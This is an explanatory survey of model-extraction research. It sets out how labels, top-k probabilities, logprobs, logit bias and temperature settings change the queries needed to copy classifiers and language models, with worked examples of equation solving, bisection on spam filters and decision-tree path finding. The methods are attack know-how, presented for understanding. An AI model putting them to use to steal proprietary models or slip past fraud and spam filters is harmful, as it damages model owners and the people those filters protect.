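# How the detail in a model's output changes the cost of extracting the model

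## What a prediction API can return and how extraction cost is counted

Model extraction means using a machine-learning model's answers to queries to copy its behaviour or recover its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Typically, a company spends money training a model, keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends an input to the API and receives an answer, and each input together with its answer counts as one query. Customers never receive the parameters, but the parameters determine every answer, so a customer who collects enough answers learns something about them.

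Some prediction services return only a label, such as "cat" for a photograph or "spam" for an e-mail, while others also return numbers, such as confidence values. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined five machine-learning services and found that four of them (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML) returned high-precision confidence values with their labels. The researchers could use those values to recover some simple models in a few dozen queries. For some types of model, extraction took up to 100 times as many queries when the confidence values were unavailable.

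Tramèr and colleagues write that someone might copy a model to avoid per-query charges, recover private training data, or find inputs that get past a spam or fraud filter. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also treats extraction as often a step towards another attack.

### From input to label

A classifier assigns an input to one of K classes. Its last layer produces K raw scores, one per class, and these scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

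pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential turns every logit into a positive number, and dividing by the sum of these numbers over all K classes makes the results add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because the exponential preserves order.

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might compute the logits 2, 1 and −1 for a picture. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 10.475. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.7054, 0.2595 and 0.0351, so the label is "cat". APIs for language models usually report the natural logarithms of such probabilities, called log-probabilities or "logprobs", which here are −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349.

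A language model is a classifier of this kind whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in two steps. Most of the network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final matrix turns the hidden state into one logit per token. Softmax then turns the logits into a probability for each possible next token. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens in the original LLaMA models and about 100,000 in GPT-4. The service picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 classifications in a row.

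### Five levels of output

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out five levels of detail in an answer, and later work has largely kept their list. For the cat picture the levels look like this:

| Level | What the API returns |
|---|---|
| Label only (a hard label) | cat |
| Label with its probability | cat 0.7054 |
| Top-k with probabilities (here k = 2) | cat 0.7054, dog 0.2595 |
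| All probabilities | cat 0.7054, dog 0.2595, fox 0.0351 |
| Raw logits | cat 2, dog 1, fox −1 |

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) numbers the same levels S1 to S5, from hardest to easiest for the extractor. The difference in information between neighbouring levels depends heavily on the number of classes. With three classes, the top two probabilities determine the third by subtraction, and with two classes, a label and its probability determine the full output. A top-5 answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens leaves 99,995 probabilities unknown, apart from their total.

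Language-model APIs have tended to return output at the third level of detail. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the reply and of up to five of the most likely candidates at each position. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production language model that returned its full logits.

Some APIs also let the user change the logits before softmax through a setting called logit bias. OpenAI's version adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user chooses. With logits z and biases b, the API returns the k largest entries of log softmax(z + b). In the example, a bias of 4 on "fox" changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, so "fox", which was missing from the top-2 answer, now ranks first with a probability of 0.665. A user can therefore reveal a token that the top-k limit would otherwise hide.

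Chat services return only text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines this text-only access as responses without token probabilities, hidden states or parameters. If the service always picks the most probable token, the text is a string of hard labels, one per token. Usually, though, the service draws each token at random according to the probabilities. A single draw is a less reliable guide than a hard label, since in the example it would be "dog" about one time in four. Many draws on the same prompt are a better guide, because their frequencies approximate the probabilities. After 100 draws, the share of "cat" estimates 0.7054 with a standard error of about 0.046. Halving that error takes four times as many draws, so sampling needs many queries to estimate a number that a logprob option returns in one.

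The list is incomplete. Some services also return an explanation with the answer, such as a map of how strongly each pixel raised or lowered the score. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) classifies such gradient-based explanations as a separate output type.

### What each level leaves open

All probabilities together still fall slightly short of the logits. Add a constant c to every logit, and each exponential grows by the factor exp(c). The factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Logits of 7, 6 and 4 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and −1. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula makes the relation explicit:

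log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The second term is the same for every class (2.349 in the example), so log-probabilities are the logits shifted by one common amount, which the user does not know. The shift leaves the differences between classes unchanged, so "cat" leads "dog" by 1 on either scale. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe this as a set of parallel diagonal lines in the space of logits, where softmax maps every point on a line to the same distribution. They choose one point per line by subtracting the average log-probability, which gives 1.333, 0.333 and −1.667 for the cat picture. The fifth level therefore adds one number per query to the fourth, namely the shift. It varies from input to input, but an extractor can ignore it by working with differences.

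A label reveals much less about the logits than probabilities do. The label "cat" shows only that the logit for "cat" is at least as high as those for "dog" and "fox". Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves every label, as does adding the same term to all of them. Tripling the example's logits to 6, 3 and −3 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.71 to 0.95 but doesn't change the label. A model and a copy with tripled logits give the same label for every input, so no number of label queries can distinguish them, whereas one answer with probabilities usually can.

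Outputs also differ in how they are rounded, at every level that contains numbers. If the API rounds to two decimals, the example becomes 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The gap in log probability between "cat" and "dog" is then 1.005 instead of the true 1, and the gap between "dog" and "fox" is 1.87 instead of 2. With one decimal, the example becomes 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. The first gap shrinks to 0.85, and the second has no finite value because zero has no logarithm. Small probabilities lose accuracy first, and nearly all the probabilities in a language model are small.

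### Three aims

Whether the missing information matters depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and colleagues separate three aims:

- **Task accuracy.** The copy should give the correct label as often as possible. The original's mistakes are of no interest, and a copy that avoids them is all the better.
- **Fidelity.** The copy should give the same label as the original, right or wrong, on as large a share as possible of inputs from some chosen distribution.
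- **Functional equivalence.** The copy should give the same output as the original on every possible input, including random noise that no customer would ever send.

A copy's accuracy can differ from its fidelity. Suppose the original is right on 90 of 100 test images. A copy that is right on all 100 would have a fidelity of 90%. A copy that is right on 90 but gets a different ten wrong than the original would have a fidelity of 80%.

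The list omits recovering the identical parameters because queries alone cannot do this for many networks. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights and bias feeding a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number does not change the network's outputs, and neither does reordering the units within a layer. Queries can therefore recover at most a functionally equivalent network.

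Papers use "fidelity" and "functionally equivalent" loosely. In their language-model work, Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for agreement on all inputs. Ito and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent, within a tolerance, if its labels match the original's often enough on a chosen distribution, which is much closer to fidelity in the sense above. The choice of distribution can greatly change the measured agreement. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained clothing classifiers on the same labelled data with different random seeds, and found that they agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random ones. Tramèr and colleagues had already measured agreement on both test data and points spread evenly across the input space, for similar reasons.

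The same paper by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much the value of detail depends on the aim of the extraction. For task accuracy, they trained copies of a 1,000-class image classifier, once on all 1,000 probabilities and once on only the top five. In the four basic comparisons, the two kinds of copy were within 0.4 percentage points of each other on both accuracy and fidelity, and the top-5 copies were slightly ahead in three, so the other 995 probabilities added almost nothing. For functional equivalence, their method needed raw logits as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have about sixteen significant digits each.

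### Counting the cost

The standard unit of cost is the query. It suits classifiers, where queries are much alike, and most experiments hold the number of queries fixed. Liu and colleagues, for example, compare methods at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. For language models the query is a rough measure, since one query may return a single token or several thousand. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure two costs. Token cost is the total number of tokens sent and received, which is what most providers bill for. Query cost is a proxy for how long the attack takes, because providers limit how many requests a customer can make in a given time. An extractor can sometimes lower one cost by raising the other, for instance by packing more tokens into fewer requests.

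Multiplying the number of tokens or queries by the provider's price gives the cost of extraction in money. In 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and at that price Tramèr and colleagues could copy a typical small model for less than ten cents. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same matrix from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

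Copying a whole chat model's abilities from its text happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. At that volume, the cost of extraction also includes getting and keeping the accounts.

Computing time is counted separately from queries, and an attack whose queries are quick to send can still need a lot of computation. In one experiment on a face-recognition model, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41,216 queries, which they estimated would take under an hour to send, and then ten hours to solve the resulting equations. The gap can be far wider. Before the hard-label work of Carlini and colleagues, the best method for recovering parameters from labels needed a manageable number of queries, but its running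 time grew exponentially with the size of the network. On the network they went on to extract, it would have taken on the order of 2²⁵⁶ steps, which no computer could carry out.

The number of queries needed also depends on the extraction method. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs by ordinary training on 4,000 of its answers, and the copy was 94.3% accurate. Using the same API, a method that also learned from unlabelled photographs reached 95.8% with 250 answers. A better algorithm can therefore reduce the number of queries as much as a more detailed output format can. A comparison between labels and probabilities shows little unless the training method, the data and the copy's architecture stay the same. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, does not rank extraction methods across papers. It recommends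 plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity.

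## Theory: how much one answer can reveal

Counting sets a floor under the number of queries, whatever method the extractor uses. Suppose the target is one of N possible models and each answer takes one of M possible values. The extractor can choose every query in the light of earlier answers, but q queries still produce at most M^q different sequences of answers. Two models that produce the same sequence look identical to the extractor. Telling all N models apart therefore requires M^q to be at least N, and taking logarithms gives

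q ≥ log₂ N / log₂ M

The numerator is the number of bits needed to specify the target, and the denominator is the most bits one answer can carry. A label chosen from c classes carries at most log₂ c bits, which is 1 bit for two classes and 3.3 bits for ten. A score with b usable bits can take 2^b distinguishable values, so it carries up to b bits.

A spam filter with 40 weights and a threshold has 41 parameters. An extractor who wants each one to 20 bits, or about one part in a million, needs 820 bits in total. Getting them from two-class labels takes at least 820 queries, while about 41 scores of 20 bits each could be enough. Guessing the last 20 bits hardly helps, because if all settings are equally likely, an extractor who stops after 800 labels succeeds at most once in a million tries.

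The minimum number of queries is thus 20 times higher for labels than for scores. Actual methods can need far more queries than this minimum, and researchers have measured gaps of 50-fold and 100-fold for simple models. The same counting gives a bound for recovering a single token's logit in a language model.

A two-class label carries a full bit only if the extractor considers both labels equally likely beforehand. If the extractor is already 99% sure the answer will be "spam", the label carries 0.08 bits on average. How close a label-only extractor can come to the minimum number of queries therefore depends on which inputs it chooses.

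### Chosen queries and random ones

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) treats extraction as active learning, in which the learner picks the inputs whose labels it wants. In its simplest example, inputs lie on a line, with one label to the left of an unknown threshold and another to the right. The extractor queries the midpoint of the interval that contains the threshold, and either label rules out half of the interval. Twenty queries narrow the interval to about a millionth of its starting length. No method can guarantee this with fewer queries, because a label with two possible values reveals at most one bit.

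Lowd and Meek (2005) had already extended bisection to many dimensions in *Adversarial Learning*. Their extractor is a spammer facing a linear filter, which multiplies each feature of a message by a weight and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer starts with one flagged message and one that gets through, and changes the features of the flagged message one at a time to match the other until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. Labels reveal only the ratios between weights, so the spammer can set the size of this weight to 1.

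The spammer then bisects on that feature to find a message just below the threshold, and moves the feature back by one unit to put the total almost exactly 1 below the threshold. From there the spammer tests every other feature separately, doubling the change until the label flips and then bisecting to find where it flips. A feature that has to change by 4 to flip the label has a weight of 1/4. The number of queries per weight grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error the spammer will accept, so finding d weights takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries. Halving the error on every weight adds only about one query per weight.

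Label-only methods can't improve much on this, because describing a half-space (a classifier with a linear boundary) to within error ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) bits (*Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, 2025). *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) presents an algorithm that needs only that many queries, and a version for labels that are sometimes wrong at random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most of their test half-spaces from labels alone with roughly 900 queries, which at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query cost about $0.09.

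Extraction takes many more labels when inputs are drawn at random than when they are chosen. After 1,000 random points on the line, the threshold lies in a gap about 1/500 as long as the whole range. The next random point has about a 1 in 500 chance of landing in that gap, and anywhere else the extractor already knows the label. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels in one dimension and d/ε in d dimensions. For the 41-parameter filter, an error of one in a million requires about 41 million random labels, compared with about 820 chosen ones.

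In this example, choosing inputs well reduces the number of queries a label-only extractor needs by far more than the 20-fold reduction from switching to scores. With scores, the choice of inputs hardly matters, because if the API returns the filter's total, each answer is a linear equation in the parameters, and 41 random inputs almost always give 41 independent equations.

Some extractors can choose inputs only from a fixed pool, such as a collection of real photographs. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) reports that, for half-spaces in two dimensions, the error falls only polynomially with the number of labels from a pool, but exponentially if the learner can make up its own inputs. The result depends on how the pool is distributed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite algorithms that need d log(1/ε) labels on natural inputs from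 some well-behaved distributions. They still consider made-up inputs the better model of extraction, since an attacker doesn't have to send realistic queries.

Bisection also needs one input on each side of the boundary, and Lowd and Meek assume that the spammer has both. If a fraud detector flags one transaction in 10,000, getting the first flag with random transactions would take about 10,000 queries, more than all the bisection in the example. Made-up inputs also help here, because, as *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* points out, a learner without noise can find the rare class in a few queries by trying points extremely far from the centre of the data, where the two classes are more nearly balanced.

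### What the count leaves out

Counting every parameter overstates how much an extractor must recover if some parameters never affect the answers. The spam filter's overall scale doesn't affect its labels, so an extractor that sees only labels has to recover 40 numbers instead of 41, which reduces the total to 800 bits.

Numeric answers can also leave parameters undetermined. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each input token gets. A single attention head with inputs of width d has a vector of d unknowns and a matrix of d² unknowns, and an extractor can recover all of them exactly from d + d² numeric answers, one per unknown. One-token inputs reveal the vector directly. With two tokens, softmax depends on a single number, which the extractor can solve for, so each answer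 becomes a linear equation in the matrix entries. If the API returns only a two-class label, bisection replaces this step and gives an approximate copy under slightly stronger assumptions. When several heads work side by side, however, different parameters can produce exactly the same output on every input, so even perfect numeric answers can't distinguish them.

The count also leaves out computing time. Lowd and Meek give an example with yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in a message. The threshold and all the weights are whole numbers, except for one extra word with a weight of 0.5. That word changes the label only if the weights of the other words in the message add up to exactly the threshold. Once the extractor has such a message, two queries confirm the effect. Finding one means solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast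 in every case. If the API returned the sum of the weights, the extractor could send any message with and without the word and subtract one sum from the other to get the word's weight.

Scores can be redundant. A full answer from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains 100,000 log-probabilities, or two million bits at 20 bits each. But the model computes all of them from a much shorter hidden state. If the hidden state has 4,000 entries and the extractor already knows the final matrix, about 4,000 of the log-probabilities determine the rest.

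Not every digit in a score is usable. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, repeatedly sent the same text to five Qwen models and found that the returned probabilities varied. With some software they varied only when the server processed other requests in the same batch, and with other software they varied even when the request ran alone. A relative error of 0.1% leaves about ten usable bits in a probability, however many digits the API prints. With ten-bit scores, extracting the 820-bit filter takes at least 82 queries instead of 41. Averaging repeated answers recovers precision only slowly, as it does with sampled labels.

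### Exact probabilities and sampled text

A sampled token is an extreme case of a noisy score. Price and colleagues treat it as a crude list of probabilities, with 1 for the token that came up and 0 for all the others. They estimate how far apart two language models are, which is easier than copying one. For texts of n tokens with at most K possible tokens at each step, the estimate takes on the order of n/ε² queries with exact probabilities. Their method for sampled tokens takes about n²K/ε², which is 2,000 times as many when n = 100 and K = 20. They prove only that a factor of about K is unavoidable, so a better method might need only about 20 times as many. Small errors in the probabilities matter little. For 100-token texts, noise becomes the main influence on the number of queries only at a relative error of about 10%.

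Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, work out the cost of copying for three kinds of answer. In their setting there are S possible inputs and A classes, inputs arrive at random, and the original draws each label according to its probabilities. The error ε is the average distance between the probabilities of the copy and those of the original. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their worst-case results convert to these query counts:

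| Answer to each random input | Queries needed | With S = 100, A = 10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled label | SA/ε² | 10,000,000 |
| The sampled label and its probability | SA/ε | 100,000 |
| All probabilities | S/ε | 10,000 |

If the model returns the probability of every label, the copier learns everything about an input the first time it appears, and the remaining error comes from inputs that have not yet appeared. If each answer includes only one label's probability, the copier must wait for each label to appear to learn its probability. If the model returns only labels, the copier must estimate every probability from how often each label appears.

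The returned probability helps only a copier who uses it properly. Zhao and Zhu show that an obvious training method, weighting each label's loss by that probability, pushes the copy towards probabilities proportional to the squares of the true ones. For the earlier cat picture, the copy's probability for "cat" would be about 0.88 instead of 0.71.

The counts in the table are pessimistic for real models because they assume that an answer about one input reveals nothing about any other. Theorems about language models need to assume some structure that links prompts, usually low rank. The rank is that of a matrix with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of the continuation given the opening. The model has rank r if every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. A hidden Markov model, an early kind of language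 model, moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states, and its rank is at most that number.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of access to low-rank models. In the first, the extractor chooses an opening and a continuation and receives the exact probability of that continuation given the opening. With this access and ordinary samples, the extractor can learn any low-rank model over two symbols in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the rank, the length of the text and the accuracy required. In the second, the extractor chooses an opening and receives one sampled continuation. The guarantee for this case also depends on a property the paper calls fidelity, which some models almost entirely lack.

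*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed that condition with an algorithm that learns any low-rank model in polynomial time from sampled continuations of chosen openings. For these models, hiding the probabilities therefore increases the queries and computation needed for extraction by at most a polynomial factor.

The extractor must be able to choose the openings. Kakade and colleagues give the example of a text of random bits whose last bit shows, with some noise, whether a secret subset of the earlier bits contains an odd number of ones. The subset can be specified with one bit per position, and a modest number of random texts contains enough information to identify it, but researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can find it from those texts. An extractor who can choose the opening sets one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, samples the last bit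 a few times and takes the majority. The result shows whether that position is in the subset, and the extractor repeats the test for the other positions.

Modern language models do not have low rank in this sense. Different prompts lead to almost entirely different continuations, so no row of the table is close to a sum of others. But in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that low-rank tables approximated tables of logits well, across a range of open models and with up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. The pattern was strong enough for them to generate a coherent reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense.

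In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) use this pattern to prove a theorem about extraction. They assume that the extractor can submit any text and receive the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, which is much more than the top few that commercial APIs have offered. With this access, their algorithm learns any model of approximately low logit rank in polynomial time. The bound is far from practical because it grows with the thirteenth power of the text's length. For 20 tokens, that factor alone is about 8 × 10¹⁶.

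The theorem also requires real models to be much closer to low rank than they are. Doubling the rank would have to cut the approximation error by a factor of about 700, but when the researchers measured this on OLMo2-1b, the error fell by only about 7%. A simplified version of the algorithm did produce readable sentences when they ran it on a very small model trained on children's stories. The theorem is therefore better evidence about which kind of access helps than about how much it would cost to copy a commercial model.

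The same algorithm can need vastly more queries when it receives sampled tokens instead of log-probabilities, because very unlikely tokens almost never come up. If the logits differ from their average by up to λ, estimating them for one prompt takes a number of samples proportional to e^(2λ) times the vocabulary size. For λ = 10, the exponential factor is about 485 million.

An attacker needs far fewer samples if the API lets users raise the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before sampling. At a temperature of 10, the logits shrink to at most 1 and the exponential factor falls to 7.4. Scaling the estimates back up also magnifies their errors, which takes 100 times as many samples to correct, but the combined factor of about 740 is still tiny compared with the original. In theory, a wide enough temperature range can therefore undo much of the protection from hiding log-probabilities.

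Without such a setting, nobody has shown that extracting a model from sampled text must take exponentially more work. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn low-logit-rank models from samples alone. They note that a sufficiently accurate algorithm would also make it possible to learn threshold functions of sparse polynomials from queries, which appears to be an open problem in learning theory.

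## Recovering simple models from numbers and from labels

Logistic regression is simple enough to extract by hand, from probabilities or from labels. It sorts inputs into two classes, such as good and bad loans. The model multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight and adds the products to an intercept β. The sigmoid function then turns the total t into the probability p of class 1:

t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β

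p = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The label is class 1 if p is above 0.5, which happens when t is positive.

### Solving for the weights

Extractors know the features they sent and the probability that came back. They want the d weights and β. The sigmoid always rises with t, so each probability comes from exactly one total, and rearranging the formula recovers it:

t = log(p / (1 − p))

The extractor can compute the right-hand side, and t is linear in the unknowns, so each answer gives one linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues call this method equation solving. There are d + 1 unknowns, so the extractor needs at least d + 1 queries. That many are enough if the equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others, which is almost always true when the inputs are random.

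Take a model with weights 2 and −1 and intercept 0.5, behind an API that returns three decimals:

| Query | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | β = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + β = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + β = −0.498 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2.000 and w₂ = −0.996. The small errors come from the three-decimal rounding.

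No query depends on an earlier answer, so the extractor can send them all in one batch. The size of the training set doesn't affect the number of queries, so a model with 40 features takes 41 queries whether its owner trained it on a thousand loans or ten million. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this could undermine a service that pays for training out of its query fees.

### Finding the same boundary from labels

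A label gives an inequality instead of an equation. In the example, the class 1 label at (0, 0) shows only that β is positive. To get precise numbers, the extractor has to find points where the label changes. The points (−1, 0) and (0, 1) are in class 0, so the boundary crosses each axis between (0, 0) and one of these points. Twenty rounds of bisection on each axis locate the crossings, at x₁ = −0.25 and x₂ = 0.5, to about one part in a million. The bisection takes 40 queries, and labeling the three starting points takes three more.

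At a crossing the total t is zero. The crossing on the first axis gives −0.25w₁ + β = 0, so w₁ = 4β, and the one on the second gives w₂ = −2β. The labels don't determine the size of β, which sets the overall scale. Someone who wants to get past a fraud filter needs only the boundary, but a rival lender who wants to set interest rates by risk also needs the scale. A single probability would supply it.

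Lowd and Meek also tried a label-only attack on realistic spam filters, where bisection does not work because a word is either in a message or not. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Their simulated spammer tried only to get one spam message through with as few word changes as possible, not to learn the weights. The algorithm started from a legitimate message and moved towards the spam by undoing one change or replacing two changes with one. It kept each step if the resulting message still got through.

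With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median run took 119,000 queries against a maximum-entropy (logistic regression) filter and 261,000 against a naive Bayes filter. With the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 10,000 and 25,000. More than half the time, the resulting message needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. But in 28% of runs against the maximum-entropy filter, the search couldn't start because the spammer never found a single word that flipped the label.

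Precise probabilities would have removed that problem. By sending a message with and without each dictionary word, the spammer could have learned all 23,000 weights of the maximum-entropy filter in about 23,000 queries, a fifth of the number it took to disguise one message.

### The 2016 comparison

The first systematic comparison came from Tramèr and colleagues, whose work a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), calls seminal. They extracted the same kinds of model with and without probabilities. The query counts are averages over several data sets:

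| Model | Queries with probabilities | Queries with labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 | 50 |
| Softmax regression, three to ten classes | 260 | 26,000 | 100 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 20, for a worse copy |

The two-class models had 2 to 112 features, so d + 1 ranged from 3 to 113. Copies made from probabilities gave the same label as the original on every test input, and their probabilities differed from the original's by less than one billionth. The Lowd–Meek method for continuous features needed 2,050 labels, about 50 per parameter, to work well.

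Tramèr and colleagues also tried adaptive retraining, which trains a provisional copy, queries the points where that copy is least certain, and retrains on all the answers so far. With 827 labels on average, it produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. An extractor who accepts 1% disagreement therefore needs about 20 times as many queries with labels as with probabilities, instead of 50 times as many.

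Label-only methods have improved since. On breast-cancer data, an algorithm from Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 400 labels, while Lowd and Meek's used more than 900 and gave a much less accurate boundary. For their largest linear model, with 64 features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 labels to reach an error of at most one in 10,000, about 14 times the 65 probabilities that equation solving would need. Label-only methods can improve little further, because specifying a direction in 64 dimensions to that precision takes about 840 bits and each label supplies at most one. Part of the 50-fold ratio was thus due to a 2005 algorithm, and the rest to how little information a label provides.

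### Why more classes and hidden units need a numerical solver

Softmax regression gives every class its own weights and intercept, and softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities. The denominator of the softmax formula contains the weights of every class, so each returned probability gives an equation that is not linear in the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations numerically. Their solver starts from a guess at the parameters, computes its probabilities on the queried inputs, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch with the returned probabilities. With a small penalty on large weights, the measure of mismatch has only one minimum, so the solver cannot get stuck at another.

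Ordinary training of a softmax model works the same way, with correct labels as the targets. The label-only attack also used ordinary training, with the labels returned by the original model as the targets. The two attacks on softmax models therefore differed mainly in output format, although the label-only attack also had the advantage of choosing its queries adaptively. So the 100-fold ratio is better evidence about output detail than the 50-fold ratio, which compares two unrelated algorithms.

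If anything, the ratio understates the value of probabilities. When the API returns all of them, the extractor can use the differences between log-probabilities, which equal the differences between logits and are therefore linear in the weights. Each query to a model with c classes then gives c − 1 linear equations, and d + 1 queries determine every difference between the classes' weights. The output depends only on these differences. For the seven data sets in the comparison, d + 1 averages 49, compared with the 260 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used. This method does not work for one-vs-rest models, which compute a separate sigmoid for each class and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

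It doesn't make a neural network linear either. Each hidden unit applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of the features, and the logits are weighted sums of the hidden units' outputs. The unknown outer weights multiply non-linear functions of the unknown inner weights, so the differences between logits remain non-linear in those weights. The solver can also end up in a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes the fit worse even though a much better fit exists elsewhere.

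More equations than unknowns help with this. Tramèr and colleagues show the effect on a network with 2,225 parameters and five classes, trained on census data:

| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Five probabilities that add up to 1 contain four independent numbers, so even 1,112 queries give about twice as many equations as unknowns. That would be plenty for a linear system, but in a non-linear one, a wrong set of parameters can fit a limited number of answers almost perfectly and still give wrong answers on other inputs. Each extra answer is another chance to rule out such a set. The solver also finished sooner with the most data, in 89 seconds instead of 155 to 195.

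With probabilities, five queries per parameter gave more than 99.9% agreement across all the data sets, and 50 per parameter gave 100% on the tested inputs. With labels, 100 queries per parameter gave 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on random inputs. No number of label queries tested matched the copies made from probabilities, so equal quality must take more than 20 times as many queries with labels, but these experiments don't show how many more. Choosing queries near the boundary helped a lot with linear models but barely improved on random queries here.

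Equation solving can also expose training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common model, stores some of its training examples and compares each new input with them, so the stored examples are among the unknowns in the equations. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 images of handwritten digits, solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, and recovered recognisable versions of the images.

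### Decision trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, until it reaches a leaf with a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. Raising income from 31,000 to 32,000 usually leaves the score unchanged, so no equation connects the score to the thresholds.

The score is still useful because few leaves have the same label and score, so the pair can serve as a tag for the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues built a path-finding attack on these tags. In their example, a tree uses a size from 0 to 100 and a colour. The extractor sends size 50 and red, and notes the tag. Red inputs with sizes 0 and 100 return different tags, so there is a threshold on each side of 50, and bisection finds them at 40 and 60. Every other colour also changes the tag, so the leaf holds red inputs with sizes between 40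 and 60. The extractor then explores other leaves, starting from the inputs that returned new tags, and stops when no unexplored leaf remains.

If two neighbouring leaves have the same label but different scores, an extractor who sees only labels cannot detect the threshold between them. For trees with yes-or-no features, if each leaf has a unique tag, the number of queries needed grows with the number of leaves times the number of features. The best label-only algorithm that Tramèr and colleagues knew of could need exponentially more queries, depending on the tree's depth.

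Path finding perfectly recovered four of eight public trees from BigML, and all four had a unique tag for every leaf or nearly every leaf. On random inputs, the least accurate copy agreed with the original 86% of the time. The original, a tree that predicts how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 different tags, and the attack missed many of its leaves.

BigML also accepted inputs with missing features, which allowed a faster attack. When the tree reached a test on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the value stored at that point. The extractor could start with a blank input and work down from the top of the tree, filling in one feature at a time to see which one changed the answer. This reduced the queries for a 318-leaf tree from 101,057 to 29,609 and recovered the steak tree with 100% agreement. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that a provider can block this shortcut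 by refusing incomplete inputs, which leaves the extractor with the slower search.

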